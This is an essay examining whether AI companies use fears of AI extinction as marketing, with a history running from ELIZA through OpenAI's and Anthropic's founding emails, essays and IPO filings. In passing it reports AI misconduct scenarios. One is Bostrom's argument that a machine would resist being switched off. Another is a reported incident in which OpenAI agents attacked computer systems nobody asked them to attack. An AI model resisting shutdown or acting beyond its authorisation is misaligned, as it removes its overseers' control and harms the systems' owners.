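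Joseph Weizenbaum of MIT wrote ELIZA in the mid-1960s. Its best-known script imitated a psychotherapist, largely by turning people's statements back into questions. *ELIZA Reinterpreted* (Shrager, 2024) argues that Weizenbaum wanted a platform for studying how people interpret and misinterpret what a machine tells them, and never meant to build a chatbot. The claims made for ELIZA came from others, who saw it as a product. In 1966, three psychiatrists wrote in a medical journal that a computer system could handle "several hundred patients an hour", in a passage reproduced by EMHIC Global.

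Weizenbaum remembered many psychiatrists as "instant converts" who kept urging him to develop ELIZA for their profession, according to Berry and Ciston (2024). His secretary had watched him work on the program for months, yet after typing a few sentences to it she asked him to leave the room. He concluded that even brief contact with a simple program could produce "powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people". He went on to warn the public about AI, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Why the Computer Scientist Behind the World’s First Chatbot Dedicated His Life*. ELIZA's history is hard to reconcile with any theory that myths need someone to promote them, since Weizenbaum tried to talk people out of theirs.

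In October 1981 the Japanese government announced that its Fifth Generation project would spend about $450 million over a decade on computers able to converse in ordinary language (Creative Computing, 1984). *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project* (Ishikawa, 1993) gives the final cost as ¥54.15 billion, or about $417 million. American experts who saw the new computer in 1989 were impressed, but the Los Angeles Times (1989) noted that it advanced AI less than people had expected. Thayer Watkins, citing a 1992 New York Times article, lists the training of hundreds or perhaps thousands of engineers among the project's benefits.

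The project also led governments abroad to spend more. Edward Feigenbaum of Stanford was the leading promoter of expert systems, programs that apply rules taken from interviews with specialists, and he co-founded three companies. He warned that Japan would overtake the United States in computing, as it had in televisions and motorcycles, unless Washington paid for a national program. *How the AI Boom Went Bust*, Haigh's article in Communications of the ACM, describes this campaign as hugely successful. Britain and Europe started their own programs, and in 1983 the Pentagon began one that included a self-driving vehicle.

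By the end of 1987 the Pentagon had given up on the vehicle. Companies that had bought expert systems to replace scarce experts had to hire new experts to maintain the systems. The computer maker DEC, whose system was the most famous success, had 59 technical staff maintaining it by 1989. Interest in AI then slumped for two decades.

Of these four cases, Feigenbaum's is the closest to what critics say is happening now, because a man with a commercial interest told a frightening story and governments paid. But the danger in his story was that a rival country would get the machine first, and nobody in the campaign raised money by warning that the machine itself might kill people.

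### Warnings from people with nothing to sell

That warning is older than Feigenbaum's campaign. In a 1951 lecture, Turing predicted that thinking machines would soon outstrip human abilities and said people should expect them to take control at some stage. Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, wrote in *Science* in 1960 that if we can't interfere with a machine once it is running, we had better be sure its purpose is the one we really want. Wiener was very unlikely to have been trying to please sponsors, because he had publicly refused to help with missile research in 1947.

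I. J. Good, a statistician who had broken codes with Turing during the war, described how machines might get out of human reach. A machine better than any person at intellectual work could design a better machine, which could design a better one still, leading to an "explosion" of intelligence. In 1962 Good guessed that this would happen in 1978. Muehlhauser found that by 1970 Good had moved the date to 1994, give or take ten years.

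I. J. Good first presented the ultraintelligent machine as humanity's salvation. He opened a 1965 paper by writing that human survival depended on building one early, and added that it would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. According to the writer James Barrat, Good suggested in 1998 that the word "survival" should be replaced by "extinction".

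Yudkowsky also started out as an enthusiast. In 2001 he set up a mailing list whose stated topics included how to speed up the arrival of superintelligence. By 2008 he was publishing papers arguing that it could destroy all human life, as Goedecke points out in *They really do think AI might kill everyone*. Yudkowsky's nonprofit lived on donations, so alarm had some value to him, but he had no AI product to promote.

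Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) brought the argument to a much larger public. Bostrom held that intelligence and goals are independent, so a very capable machine could have almost any goal. Whatever the goal, the machine would usually be better able to achieve it if it had more resources and no one switched it off, so it could come into conflict with people without hating them.

This fear predates the companies, but they could still have put it to new use. Goedecke argues that people who spelled out their beliefs for two decades, when talk of AI was still science fiction, deserve to be treated as sincere. The argument is persuasive for Yudkowsky, but less so for an executive who took up the subject once he had shares to sell.

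Skeptics also use the age of the fear as an argument. *The Same Old Fantasies Behind AI and New Technology* (Farrell, 2025), a review of Adam Becker's book *More Everything Forever*, traces today's debate to science fiction and thought experiments that long predate the working models. On this view, people who reached their conclusions before seeing the technology can't have drawn them from evidence about it. But Wiener's point applies to any machine that acts on a badly chosen goal faster than people can correct it, including kinds he never saw. Engineers can check whether a language model does this.

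### How the fear helped to found the companies

Émile Torres, one of the scholars who coined the term TESCREAL, argues in Salon's *AI doomers have warned of the tech-pocalypse* that nobody has done more to speed up the race to AGI than the people who warn about it. Torres begins with the Singularity Summit, a conference that Yudkowsky founded in 2006 with Ray Kurzweil and the investor Peter Thiel. Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg spoke there in 2010, when they were about to start DeepMind and needed money. By Torres's account, Hassabis followed Thiel to his mansion and asked him for funding, and Thiel gave $1.85 million.

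The next year Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, invested in DeepMind. Yudkowsky's blog posts had persuaded him that AGI could wipe out humanity. In 2021 Tallinn led a $124 million funding round for Anthropic. DeepMind's founders shared at least some of their backers' fears. In 2011, when the company was a year old and little known, Legg wrote that AGI was his "number 1 risk for this century".

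Elon Musk recommended Bostrom's book on Twitter in August 2014, and Sam Altman praised it on his blog early in 2015, the year they and others started OpenAI. Altman later wrote that Yudkowsky had been "critical in the decision to start OpenAI" and had helped DeepMind get funding. Torres thinks Altman was partly teasing Yudkowsky but was also right.

Without the doomers, large technology companies would probably still have ended up competing over AI, though perhaps later and with less talk of AGI. Torres suggests that there probably wouldn't be a race at all, but this seems too strong. In 2012 Geoffrey Hinton and two of his students won an image-recognition contest with a neural network, and large technology companies began hiring people who could build such networks. Facebook chose Yann LeCun, who dismisses talk of extinction, to run its laboratory.

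Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of language models, argues in *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity* that the doomers exaggerated how close AGI was. By doing so, he says, they gave the companies free publicity, helped to make them rich and convinced the White House that their models were critical to national survival. Marcus thinks most of the doomers meant well. He offers no way to separate the effect of their warnings from the effect of the products, which hundreds of millions of people were using by then. Later events have also weakened his charge of exaggeration. He quotes a 2025 draft in which he saw no evidence that AI could outcompete human scientists at anything beyond menial work, but in 2026 AI systems proved several famous mathematical conjectures.

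Torres concludes that governments shouldn't listen to people who drill a hole in a boat and then ask to be captain. Helping to create a danger is a good reason not to be put in charge of it, but the danger may still be real. In 1939 the physicist Leo Szilard, afraid that Germany would build an atomic bomb, drafted the letter in which Albert Einstein alerted President Roosevelt. The letter helped start the American program and so hastened the weapon Szilard feared. Germany never came close to a bomb, but he was right that one could be built.

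If Torres is right about how these companies were founded, it is also harder to believe that the story of AI's dangers began as a cynical pitch. Warnings could have led Tallinn to invest, or Altman to start a company, only if the two men took them seriously.

### Tobacco and nuclear power

Most industries deny that their products are dangerous. *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* (Kayser-Bril, 2026) describes a December 1953 meeting at the Plaza Hotel in New York, where American cigarette executives discussed the evidence against smoking and decided to call for more research. Other industries copied them. Even nuclear companies, whose accidents can be catastrophic, always played down the risk. Kayser-Bril thinks AI executives are doing something new by talking up future catastrophes to draw attention away from present harms.

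Kayser-Bril suggests that the executives saw the power of this story in the spring of 2023 and began using it, but Legg's remark dates from 2011. Kayser-Bril also writes that American government documents from 2016 never listed societal collapse among AI's risks. However, a White House report from October of that year mentioned the possibility of human extinction, though it advised that such worries should have little effect on current policy.

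The contrast with tobacco is real, but cigarette makers had less to gain from candor. The dangers of cigarettes and nuclear power didn't make either product more appealing to customers. With AI, the ability that would make a model dangerous is often the one customers pay for, since a program that can find weak points in a bank's computers can also help the bank fix them. A warning about AI can therefore also advertise it, as Serazio argues. Admitting the danger would also have exposed cigarette makers to lawsuits because their product was already killing customers, whereas nobody can sue an AI company over a catastrophe that hasn't happened.

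People have warned about their own work before. In 1974 leading molecular biologists called for a halt to some experiments that combined DNA from different species, and the next year they agreed on safety rules at a conference in Asilomar, California. The experiments turned out to be much safer than they had feared. Few people accuse them of using the warning as marketing, though some later made fortunes in biotechnology. They stopped the experiments while they worked out the rules, whereas the AI executives who signed the 2023 statement on extinction did not stop their work.

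### Forecasts that came true late

A 2020 Conversable Economist post warns against concluding from the failures since 1957 that today's promises will fail too, and the argument for that conclusion has weakened since. A computer did become the best chess player in the world, and computers have now proved important theorems, nearly sixty years after Simon's deadline. Rosenblatt told reporters in 1958 that later perceptrons would recognize people and call out their names, and that a machine might one day translate speech instantly into another language. A cheap phone can now do both, using neural networks. Smithsonian magazine's *In the Early Days of Machine Learning* counts his machine among the forerunners of modern AI.

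The early forecasters were bad at predicting dates, but they were often better at predicting what would eventually be built. Their record should make people wary of any executive who names a year, but it does little to show whether what he describes will ever exist. There are also fewer past forecasts to learn from than the jokes about AI suggest. Of the 65 published predictions Muehlhauser examined, only five came from the field's founders before 1971. Most of the rest came from a small circle of futurists or from a single series of interviews.

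Skeptics have a mixed record too. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued in 1965 that the methods of the day would not lead to general intelligence, and Muehlhauser judges that he was largely right, for roughly the right reasons. But Dreyfus often wrote as though no digital computer could achieve it, when his arguments applied only to computers programmed in the style of the 1960s. In a leading 1983 textbook, Elaine Rich gave neural networks two sentences. She wrote that no attempt to build a learning program from a random network had met "with any degree of success", but ChatGPT and Claude are both neural networks that began with random connections.

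## What the companies have said in public

After someone threw a Molotov cocktail at his house in April 2026, Altman (2026) wrote that he had underestimated "the power of words and narratives". He wrote this on his personal blog, which is a useful record of how his narrative developed because it predates his AI company. Dario Amodei has published long essays since 2024. Both men have changed their emphasis over the years, sometimes toward what their companies needed and sometimes away from it.

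### Altman before OpenAI

Critics of OpenAI often quote *Successful people*, a two-paragraph post that Altman wrote for aspiring start-up founders in 2013, two years before OpenAI existed. In it he passed on a saying he had heard from Qi Lu, then a Microsoft executive, that successful people create companies, more successful people create countries and "the most successful people create religions". Altman agreed that the best founders are on a mission to create something like a religion, and wrote that they form a company once it turns out to be the easiest way to do so. The post is good evidence that he knew a mission can attract followers, but it does little to show that he later made one up, since the founders he describes have the mission first.

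By February 2015 Altman was running Y Combinator, a firm that invests in start-ups. Altman (2015), in *Machine intelligence, part 1*, called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". He thought an engineered virus was a more certain danger but less likely to kill everyone. Like Bostrom, whose book he recommended, he argued that a machine could wipe people out without hating them, much as people wash their hands without ill will toward bacteria. He wrote that people might not be able to survive the development of such a machine.

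The post doesn't mention cures, abundance or a product. Altman explained that he had planned to write only about remedies for the danger, but readers of his drafts made it clear that he first had to explain why anyone should be afraid. So he didn't pick the subject because readers were already frightened. But if he already planned to start an AI laboratory within the year, he might have wanted to make readers receptive to it. That June he said AI would probably end the world, but that people would build "great companies" first. Shin (2023) takes the remark as at least partly a joke.

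### A duty to humanity

In December 2015 Altman, Musk and the other founders announced OpenAI as a nonprofit that would try to benefit humanity as a whole, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". They needed to recruit researchers whom Google could pay more, and freedom from shareholders was part of what they offered. They wrote that it was hard to imagine how much human-level AI could help society, and equally hard to imagine how much harm it could do.

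OpenAI went further in its 2018 charter. "Our primary fiduciary duty is to humanity," the company wrote, in a passage that Euronews (2026) quotes. In the next sentence, it said it would need "substantial resources" to fulfill that duty. A fiduciary is someone legally required to act in another person's interest, such as a trustee managing a child's inheritance. If the trustee cheats, somebody can sue on the child's behalf. Humanity never appointed OpenAI and can't sue it, though a state attorney general can hold a charity to its stated purpose. In practice, the company's leaders decide what humanity's interest is and whether they have served it.

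The charter also promised that OpenAI would stop competing and start helping if another project that shared its values and took safety seriously came close to building AGI first. OpenAI would also judge whether a rival met those conditions. Still, a company that only wanted to win would have had little reason to make this promise.

### Cures, if someone builds the data centers

Six years later, when OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, Altman described the mission differently. He recalled that the founders had expected to create AI and use it to produce benefits for the world, but said it now looked as though OpenAI would create AI and other people would use it to produce those benefits. He added that OpenAI was a business and would find plenty of things to charge for.

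In September 2024 Sam Altman published *The Intelligence Age*, an essay for the general public, nine days before OpenAI closed a $6.6 billion funding round. He predicted that people would fix the climate and discover all of physics, and he didn't mention extinction, which he had warned about in 2015. He warned instead that without enough chips and other infrastructure, AI would become so scarce that people would fight wars over it and mostly the rich would use it.

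In *The Gentle Singularity* (2025), Altman wrote that "the takeoff has started" and that intelligence "too cheap to meter" was within reach. Lewis Strauss, who ran the American atomic energy program, had used the same phrase about electricity in 1954. Altman's first step on the best path forward was solving the alignment problem, which means getting AI systems to pursue what people really want. But his example of misaligned AI was social media feeds that keep people scrolling. He also predicted that systems able to work out novel insights would probably arrive in 2026.

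Altman tied salvation to a request most directly that September, in a post called "Abundant Intelligence". He wrote that with ten gigawatts of computing power, AI might work out how to cure cancer or how to tutor every student on earth. If computing power stayed scarce, people would have to choose between the two, and "no one wants to make that choice, so let's go build". He wanted a factory that could produce a gigawatt of AI infrastructure every week, and said he would explain the financing later in the year. The argument holds only if a shortage of computing power is what prevents a cure, and if OpenAI would use the new capacity to find one. A week later OpenAI launched Sora, an app for making and sharing short AI videos. Within days Altman wrote that people were generating far more video than expected, often for tiny audiences, and that OpenAI would "have to somehow make money" from it.

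Altman's definition of AGI loosened over the same period. In February 2025 he called AGI "a weakly defined term" and said it generally meant a system that could tackle increasingly complex problems, at human level, in many fields. Unlike the charter's definition, this one didn't require the system to be autonomous or to outperform people. In a footnote he said he wasn't changing the definitions in OpenAI's contract with Microsoft, so OpenAI was using one meaning with the public and another with its largest investor. A month earlier, he had written that OpenAI knew how to build AGI "as we have traditionally understood it", a claim readers could check only if they knew which definition he meant.

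### New principles for a company about to sell shares

*Our principles* (Altman, 2026) keeps the sentence about AGI benefiting all of humanity but drops the fiduciary duty and the promise to stop competing. OpenAI now expects periods when it will need to "collaborate" with governments and other AGI efforts before going further, a weaker commitment than the promise to stop competing. Altman also reserved the right to change the principles, provided OpenAI is open about when and why.

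Sam Altman presented a choice between a handful of companies controlling superintelligence and people holding power in a decentralized way. The Decoder's *Sam Altman outlines five principles that double as justification* points out that he leaves out a third possibility, a field of many competing providers. Altman's version of decentralization is that everyone gets access to AI, but access doesn't give people control over it. He did write that key decisions should be made through democratic processes and not by AI laboratories alone. He also wrote that OpenAI's odder business decisions, such as buying huge amounts of computing power on relatively small revenue, came from its belief in universal prosperity. That explanation could reassure investors worried about the spending and persuade citizens worried about data centers to put up with them.

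In June 2026 OpenAI promised to give everyone on Earth "a personal AGI". It published the plan the day it disclosed that it had confidentially filed for a share offering, according to The Executive Brief's *Sam Altman and Jakub Pachocki map OpenAI’s “third phase” and IPO-day priorities*. OpenAI also said that "entirely automating everything is not the future we want". The previous autumn it had aimed to build an AI that could do research on its own by March 2028, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI now says "entirely automating everything is not the future we want"*. Under the June plan, AI would do a significant fraction of the research "in tandem" with people.

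In July 2025, Mark Zuckerberg had already promised "personal superintelligence" for everyone and criticized others in the industry who wanted to automate all valuable work. Zuckerberg has never taken talk of extinction very seriously, so the two men made nearly the same promise despite holding opposite views of the danger. The promise is probably just a good way to sell AI to the public.

### Amodei's paired essays

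Amodei published *Machines of Loving Grace* in October 2024, partly to answer his reputation as a doomer. He began by explaining that he had said little about AI's benefits before because he didn't want to sound like a propagandist, and because he disliked hearing AI leaders talk as if they were prophets leading their people to salvation. Yet the essay is the most detailed salvation story any of these executives has produced. Over some 14,000 words, he argued that powerful AI could compress the next fifty to a hundred years of progress in biology into five or ten.

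The companion piece, *The Adolescence of Technology*, came out in January 2026 and dealt with the dangers. Amodei warned that winter that "humanity is about to be handed almost unimaginable power", a line quoted in Gizmodo's *The AI Doomers Who Are Playing With Fire*. The sentence leaves out who is handing over the power. One answer is Anthropic, and a reader might then ask whether the company could simply not hand it over.

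In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay written in the autumn for governments, rival companies and the public, Amodei (2026) combined the promise of salvation with a warning of disaster. He wrote that AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years, and mentioned that his father had died of a disease that became curable a few years later. He also feared that a swarm of AI agents could take over the entire internet within six to twelve months. He wanted companies to slow down, and complained that warnings like his got Anthropic accused of hype and regulatory capture. He argued that slowing down had made little sense in 2023 because researchers could not learn much about the dangers from the weaker models of that time.

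That explains why he signed the 2023 statement on extinction risk without backing a pause. It is also convenient for Anthropic, since by this reasoning the right time to slow down came only after the company had become a leading AI developer.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, describes what he thinks Anthropic adds as a "Race to the Top". In his account, Anthropic adopts a responsible practice, recruits join because of it, and rivals copy it to stop losing people. He tells new hires to let the companies they turned down know that they chose Anthropic because of "some responsible or positive practice X", and says rivals soon become much more interested in X. He gives no example of X in that passage. He concedes that the strategy works better for a company in the lead, and that being in the lead speeds up the whole field.

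Amodei rejects a pause because he thinks authoritarian states must not build AI first and believes people can build it safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that this was impossible. His argument depends on the claim that the world is safer with Anthropic in it, which nobody can test against a world without Anthropic. It also depends on trusting the company to judge when to quit.

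In *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* (2026), the computer scientist Cal Newport says nobody knows how to build a superintelligent machine, and that companies avoid this problem by claiming their models will work it out for themselves. He calls this idea of AI building better AI, known as recursive self-improvement, a "rhetorical crutch" that dates from I. J. Good's 1965 paper. He is right that it lets a speaker avoid explaining how the machine would be built. But Amodei says the process began to speed up progress in the summer of 2026, which is a claim about the present that outsiders with access to a company's records can check.

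### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic's share-offering filing became public on October 26, 2026. Buyers can sue if a company misstates or omits an important fact in such a filing. Lawyers therefore list every danger they can think of, because leaving one out could hurt the company far more than an unnecessary warning would. As evidence of what executives believe, a warning in a filing is weaker than people often suppose, and a boast is stronger.

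Anthropic's IPO filing warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", according to *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026). Risk factors took up 93 of its 335 pages, compared with 38 of more than 250 in SpaceX's filing (Ortutay, 2026, *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*). *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) reports that Anthropic used 69,800 words on risk, the quantum computing company Quantinuum 50,400 and Meta 15,600. Hardly anyone expects quantum computers to cause human extinction, so most of the length of Anthropic's section must come from ordinary legal caution. Anthropic also warned that it might fail to keep key staff and that it was unclear whether its spending on safety would pay off (The Straits Times, 2026, *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’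 in IPO filing*).

Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who takes the danger of AI very seriously, argues in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) that Anthropic played down that danger "quite a lot" in the filing. He found that the company mentioned existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, and treated the problem of controlling AI mostly as a routine one. In his view, Anthropic wanted credit for a grand mission while sounding as much as possible like a normal business.

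If he is right, Anthropic toned down its talk of extinction when addressing investors, which counts against the view that executives use such talk to impress them. But the company still appealed to its mission. Ortutay observes that it presented the share offering itself as a step toward reducing the risks of AI, so buyers could feel they were helping to prevent a catastrophe as well as hoping to make money.

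Mowshowitz also reports that recursive self-improvement is the core of Anthropic's business plan, and that the company told investors it would lose to its rivals without it. Five weeks later, Amodei called for legal limits on how fast recursive self-improvement can proceed. The two positions are compatible if the limits apply to every company, and Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic doesn't intend to slow frontier development on its own.

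### If doom sells, why don't more companies sell it?

In December 2024 the journalist Garrison Lovely looked at what the heads of the largest technology companies had said about extinction. Nine of the world's ten most valuable companies were then technology firms, and if frightening people about AI were good for business, their chiefs should have been doing it. Most dismissed the danger or avoided the subject. Satya Nadella of Microsoft said in 2023 that he was "not at all worried" about AGI arriving, or arriving fast. Jeff Bezos of Amazon had called the idea of an AI overlord overhyped. Among the current heads of the giants, only Elon Musk had plainly called AI an existential risk. (Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, did sign the 2023 statement.)

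| Speaker | Date and audience | Danger story | Salvation story |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk | October 2014, students at MIT | Building AI is "summoning the demon" | None |
| Mark Zuckerberg, Meta | 2016, interview | Fear of an AI takeover is "more hysterical" than valid | None |
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | January 2023, start-up investors | The bad case is "lights out for all of us" | The best case is almost too good to imagine |
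| Jensen Huang, Nvidia | November 2023, *New Yorker* readers | None; AI works no differently from a microwave | None |
| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | May 2023, the public; April 2025, television viewers | Signed the statement on extinction | AI may help to end all disease, perhaps within a decade |
| Elon Musk, xAI | April 2026, followers on X | AI will cause unemployment | The government can send everyone a "universal high income" |
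| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | September 2026, governments and rivals | AI agents could take over the internet within a year | Cures for most major diseases in five to ten years |

Lovely's comparison refutes the idea that talk of extinction is a plot by Big Tech as a whole. It is weaker evidence against the claim that such talk helps particular firms, because companies in the same industry don't all advertise the same way. Microsoft and Amazon already had customers, profits and reputations built over decades. OpenAI and Anthropic had to persuade investors to put billions of dollars into laboratories that were losing money, and persuade researchers to join them, so they had a greater need for a story about why their work mattered more than anything else.

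The evidence doesn't fit that reply very well. Google has funded DeepMind since 2014, yet Hassabis signed the statement on extinction. Mistral, a French company founded in 2023, badly needed money, but its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, told The New York Times in 2024 that the rhetoric about AGI was about creating God and that, as an atheist, he didn't believe in AGI. Mistral still raised its money. New companies can evidently tell other stories, and founders' existing beliefs seem to explain which one they choose at least as well as financial need does.

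The executives who dismiss the danger have an interest in doing so, just as Altman does in warning of it. Huang sells chips to nearly everyone who builds AI, so a slowdown would reduce his sales. Meta and Mistral have given away models for anyone to run, and rules against releasing dangerous models would affect such companies first.

### Quieter until the summer of 2026, then much louder

Lovely also noticed that Altman's warnings had softened as OpenAI grew. In November 2023 Altman said he didn't think everyone would go extinct and that it was "going to be great". Amodei also sounded more optimistic in his 2024 essay, though Lovely thought he was the most sincerely worried of the executives surveyed, apart from Musk. Both men now had investors, lawyers and regulators to think about, and Lovely suspected that fear of regulation mattered most.

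The pattern held through 2025 and into spring 2026, with exceptions. In *AI progress and recommendations*, published in November 2025, OpenAI still described the risks of superintelligence as potentially catastrophic. After the attack on Altman's house, the company's policy chief, Chris Lehane, complained that some of the talk about AI was "not necessarily responsible". Gizmodo replied that the executives themselves had been the doomers for as long as it suited them. Altman was more generous in a post that week, calling the fear and anxiety about AI justified.

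*AI Companies Spent Three Years Selling Fear* (The State of AI, June 2026) relayed a report from Newport that some investors had privately asked founders to stop terrifying customers. The article isn't strong evidence, since it comes from a marketing publisher and names no investor. It also predicted that the companies would stop using the language of fear before they sold shares and start talking about uptime and compliance.

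In September, Altman wrote that humans could lose control of AI or that a few people could use it to impose their worldview on everyone else, and that OpenAI was "unapologetically on Team Humanity". *Sam Altman reveals the 2 AI threats that scare him most* (Scribner, 2026) reported that Altman, Amodei and Musk were all calling for a slowdown. The phrase "Team Humanity" puts a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars on the same side as everyone else, against AI. People who worry more about the company than about AI may not accept that division.

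On November 30, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. They cited human empowerment and control as reasons both to set limits and to keep building. Laboratories would have to show that their safeguards worked before each increase in capability (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). Altman and Brockman also wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*). This position is closer to Altman's post of February 2015 than to anything he published in 2024 or 2025.

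The marketing theory had been used to explain why the companies would get quieter, so it can't also be credited with explaining why they got louder, even if they did so just when they most wanted attention. Amodei's stated reasons were faster progress and an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems nobody had asked them to attack. Staff were also resigning and speaking out, so silence would have been harder to keep up.

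Amodei's November essay committed Anthropic to delays that cost money. The company put off the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, according to *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026). It will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to improve later ones, and this delay could grow over time, according to *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (The Straits Times, 2026).

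In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) was nearly speechless at how little Anthropic was willing to slow down. He thinks the danger is real, and had already compared Amodei to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who proposes to slow from 90 kilometers an hour to 50. He now thinks 85 would be more accurate. If six more generations of Claude separate the takeoff of self-improvement from the dangerous level of capability, as he supposes for the sake of argument, a 14-day wait for each would add up to twelve weeks.

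## What leaders and staff have said in private or on leaving

On May 25, 2015, three months after he warned the public about machine intelligence, Altman wrote in a private email to Elon Musk that humanity could "almost definitely not" be stopped from developing AI. If it was going to happen anyway, he thought it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". He suggested a Manhattan Project for AI, in which a nonprofit would hold the technology for the world and the researchers would earn "startup-like compensation if it works".

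The email is public because Musk, who helped found OpenAI and left in 2018, sued Altman and the company in 2024. Each side has released messages that help its case. Nobody wrote these messages for customers, but many went to Musk, who already feared AI and could afford to fund a laboratory. Someone who wanted Musk's money but did not fear AI might have sent him much the same email.

### What frightened the founders

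Some early plans are hard to explain as a show for anyone. Field, in *All the evidence unveiled so far in Musk v. Altman*, describes an October 2015 exchange in which Altman proposed a safety board that would act as a "second key" for releasing anything dangerous. The next month Altman wrote that the bylaws would require the board's consent before anyone released technology that might endanger humanity, and that the researchers' contracts would mention the rule. Musk wrote that if he really believed AI might be the biggest near-term threat to human existence, "action should follow belief", so he would give the laboratory time he owed to SpaceX and Tesla.

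Much of the fear in these messages is of a particular person or company. Altman was worried about Google. Musk told Greg Brockman, another founder, in February 2016 that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress", because he thought Demis Hassabis's company wanted one mind to rule the world. By 2017 Sutskever and Brockman were afraid of Musk. Fear of a rival is compatible with ambition, since beating the rival would end the fear and satisfy the ambition.

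The founders also discussed extinction. On a call in September 2017, Sutskever suggested that the mission was to minimize existential risk by building friendly AGI. Four months later, Brockman wrote to Musk that "it doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies". Nobody in the released emails treats the danger as a joke or as a story for outsiders, though we would expect such remarks in private if the founders were cynical about it.

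### What they calculated

The same people thought hard about how they would sound. In November 2015 Brockman sent Musk a draft of OpenAI's launch announcement and said he wanted to shift the conversation toward "humanity winning rather than any particular group or company". He thought this was probably the best way to turn OpenAI into a leading research institution. Musk saw "a lot of value to having the public root for us to succeed". He also wanted to announce a commitment of $1 billion, because he thought a smaller number would sound hopeless next to what Google and Facebook were spending. In December he told Altman that "the whole point of this release is to attract top talent".

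OpenAI's founders used pay as well as lofty language to keep their recruits. On launch day, Altman heard that DeepMind was about to make everyone large counteroffers, and he asked Musk whether he could raise salaries by $100,000 to $200,000. Brockman later wrote that they had raised everyone's pay by $100,000 the day after the launch and asked each person to promise to ignore other offers.

Altman also had a letter on regulation in hand. In June 2015 he told Musk that "the right plan" was to wait until the laboratory was under way before publishing it, with a message about the constraints the world needed for safety. He was timing a call for rules to suit his own project, but he didn't oppose the rules, and a month earlier he had promised that the laboratory would support all regulation.

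In a message on January 2, 2016, Sutskever gave a safety reason for OpenAI to become less open later and a recruiting reason to stay open for now. Someone had written to Musk to object that giving away AI research might make the world less safe. Sutskever partly agreed. He wrote that if AI improved too fast for anyone to react, and if safe AI was harder to build than unsafe AI, then publishing everything would help someone unscrupulous with a lot of hardware. OpenAI should therefore become less open as it got closer to building AI. He said the "Open" in its name meant that everyone should share the benefits, and it was "totally OK to not share the science". In parentheses he added that sharing everything was still the right strategy for now, "for recruitment purposes". Musk replied, "Yup".

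Eleven weeks later a fact-checker at *Wired* asked whether OpenAI was giving away all its research. Brockman drafted an answer and showed it to Musk. In it, Brockman wrote that giving research away was best in the short term, but that OpenAI might later hold back a dangerous technology. He included Sutskever's safety reason but left out the one about recruiting. The draft was consistent with what the founders had told one another, but it would have given readers a better impression of them than the emails would.

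Brockman put the connection most plainly in a January 2018 email, which OpenAI (2024) later published to defend itself: "Our biggest tool is the moral high ground." To keep it, he wrote, OpenAI had to try its best to remain a nonprofit, put real effort into safety where other institutions had a "fig leaf", give governments advice they could trust, and be seen to provide a public good. He added that its fiduciary duty should be to humanity, and that it should refuse to destroy the world in a race to the finish. Both ideas appeared in the charter a few months later. A sincere person would do most of the things on his list anyway, but he presented them as ways to keep OpenAI's biggest tool, in the same email that reported a "very large appetite" for OpenAI among investors.

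### The quarrel over who would control AGI

By the summer of 2017, OpenAI's founders thought they needed billions of dollars, far more than a charity could expect to raise, and they began to negotiate over a for-profit company. Musk wanted most of the shares and wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control of the company". According to OpenAI, he said he didn't care about the shares for himself but needed $80 billion for a city on Mars.

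On September 20, Sutskever and Brockman emailed Musk and Altman with the subject line "Honest Thoughts". They reminded Musk that OpenAI existed "to avoid an AGI dictatorship", and said it would be a bad idea to create a company in which he could become the dictator if he chose. After almost two years of building the laboratory with Altman, they told him that his reasons for wanting to be chief executive kept changing, and asked, "Is AGI truly your primary motivation?"

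They also admitted that they had let the prospect of a financial return in two or three years drive their decisions, and that they had kept quiet about Musk's control because they thought their own shares were good enough. They compared this to the attitude of AI experts who ignore safety because they don't really believe they will build AGI. This is the most useful passage in the correspondence because it shows how money influences people who do believe they will build it. Both men still feared a dictatorship, but for some weeks they had not brought it up. Musk answered their admission within minutes, saying that discussions were over and that he would stop funding OpenAI until they made a firm commitment to stay.

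Altman replied that he remained enthusiastic about the nonprofit. He may have meant it, but he also had a financial reason to say so. In notes that Field summarizes, Shivon Zilis, Musk's go-between with OpenAI, told Musk that Altman had said Holden Karnofsky, a leader in effective altruism, disliked the move to a for-profit structure and might give more money if OpenAI stayed a nonprofit.

### Brockman's journal and the trial

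Brockman kept a journal, and a journal has no donor to please. Musk's lawyers obtained it, and Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers quoted from it in January 2026 when she sent the case to trial. Roytburg (2026), in *Musk vs. Altman*, considered it the most damaging evidence of fraud that Musk had. In 2017 Brockman had asked himself, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" That November he wrote that the founders couldn't tell Musk they were committed to the nonprofit, because "if three months later we're doing b-corp then it was a lie". (A b-corp, or public benefit corporation, is a for-profit company with a stated public purpose.)

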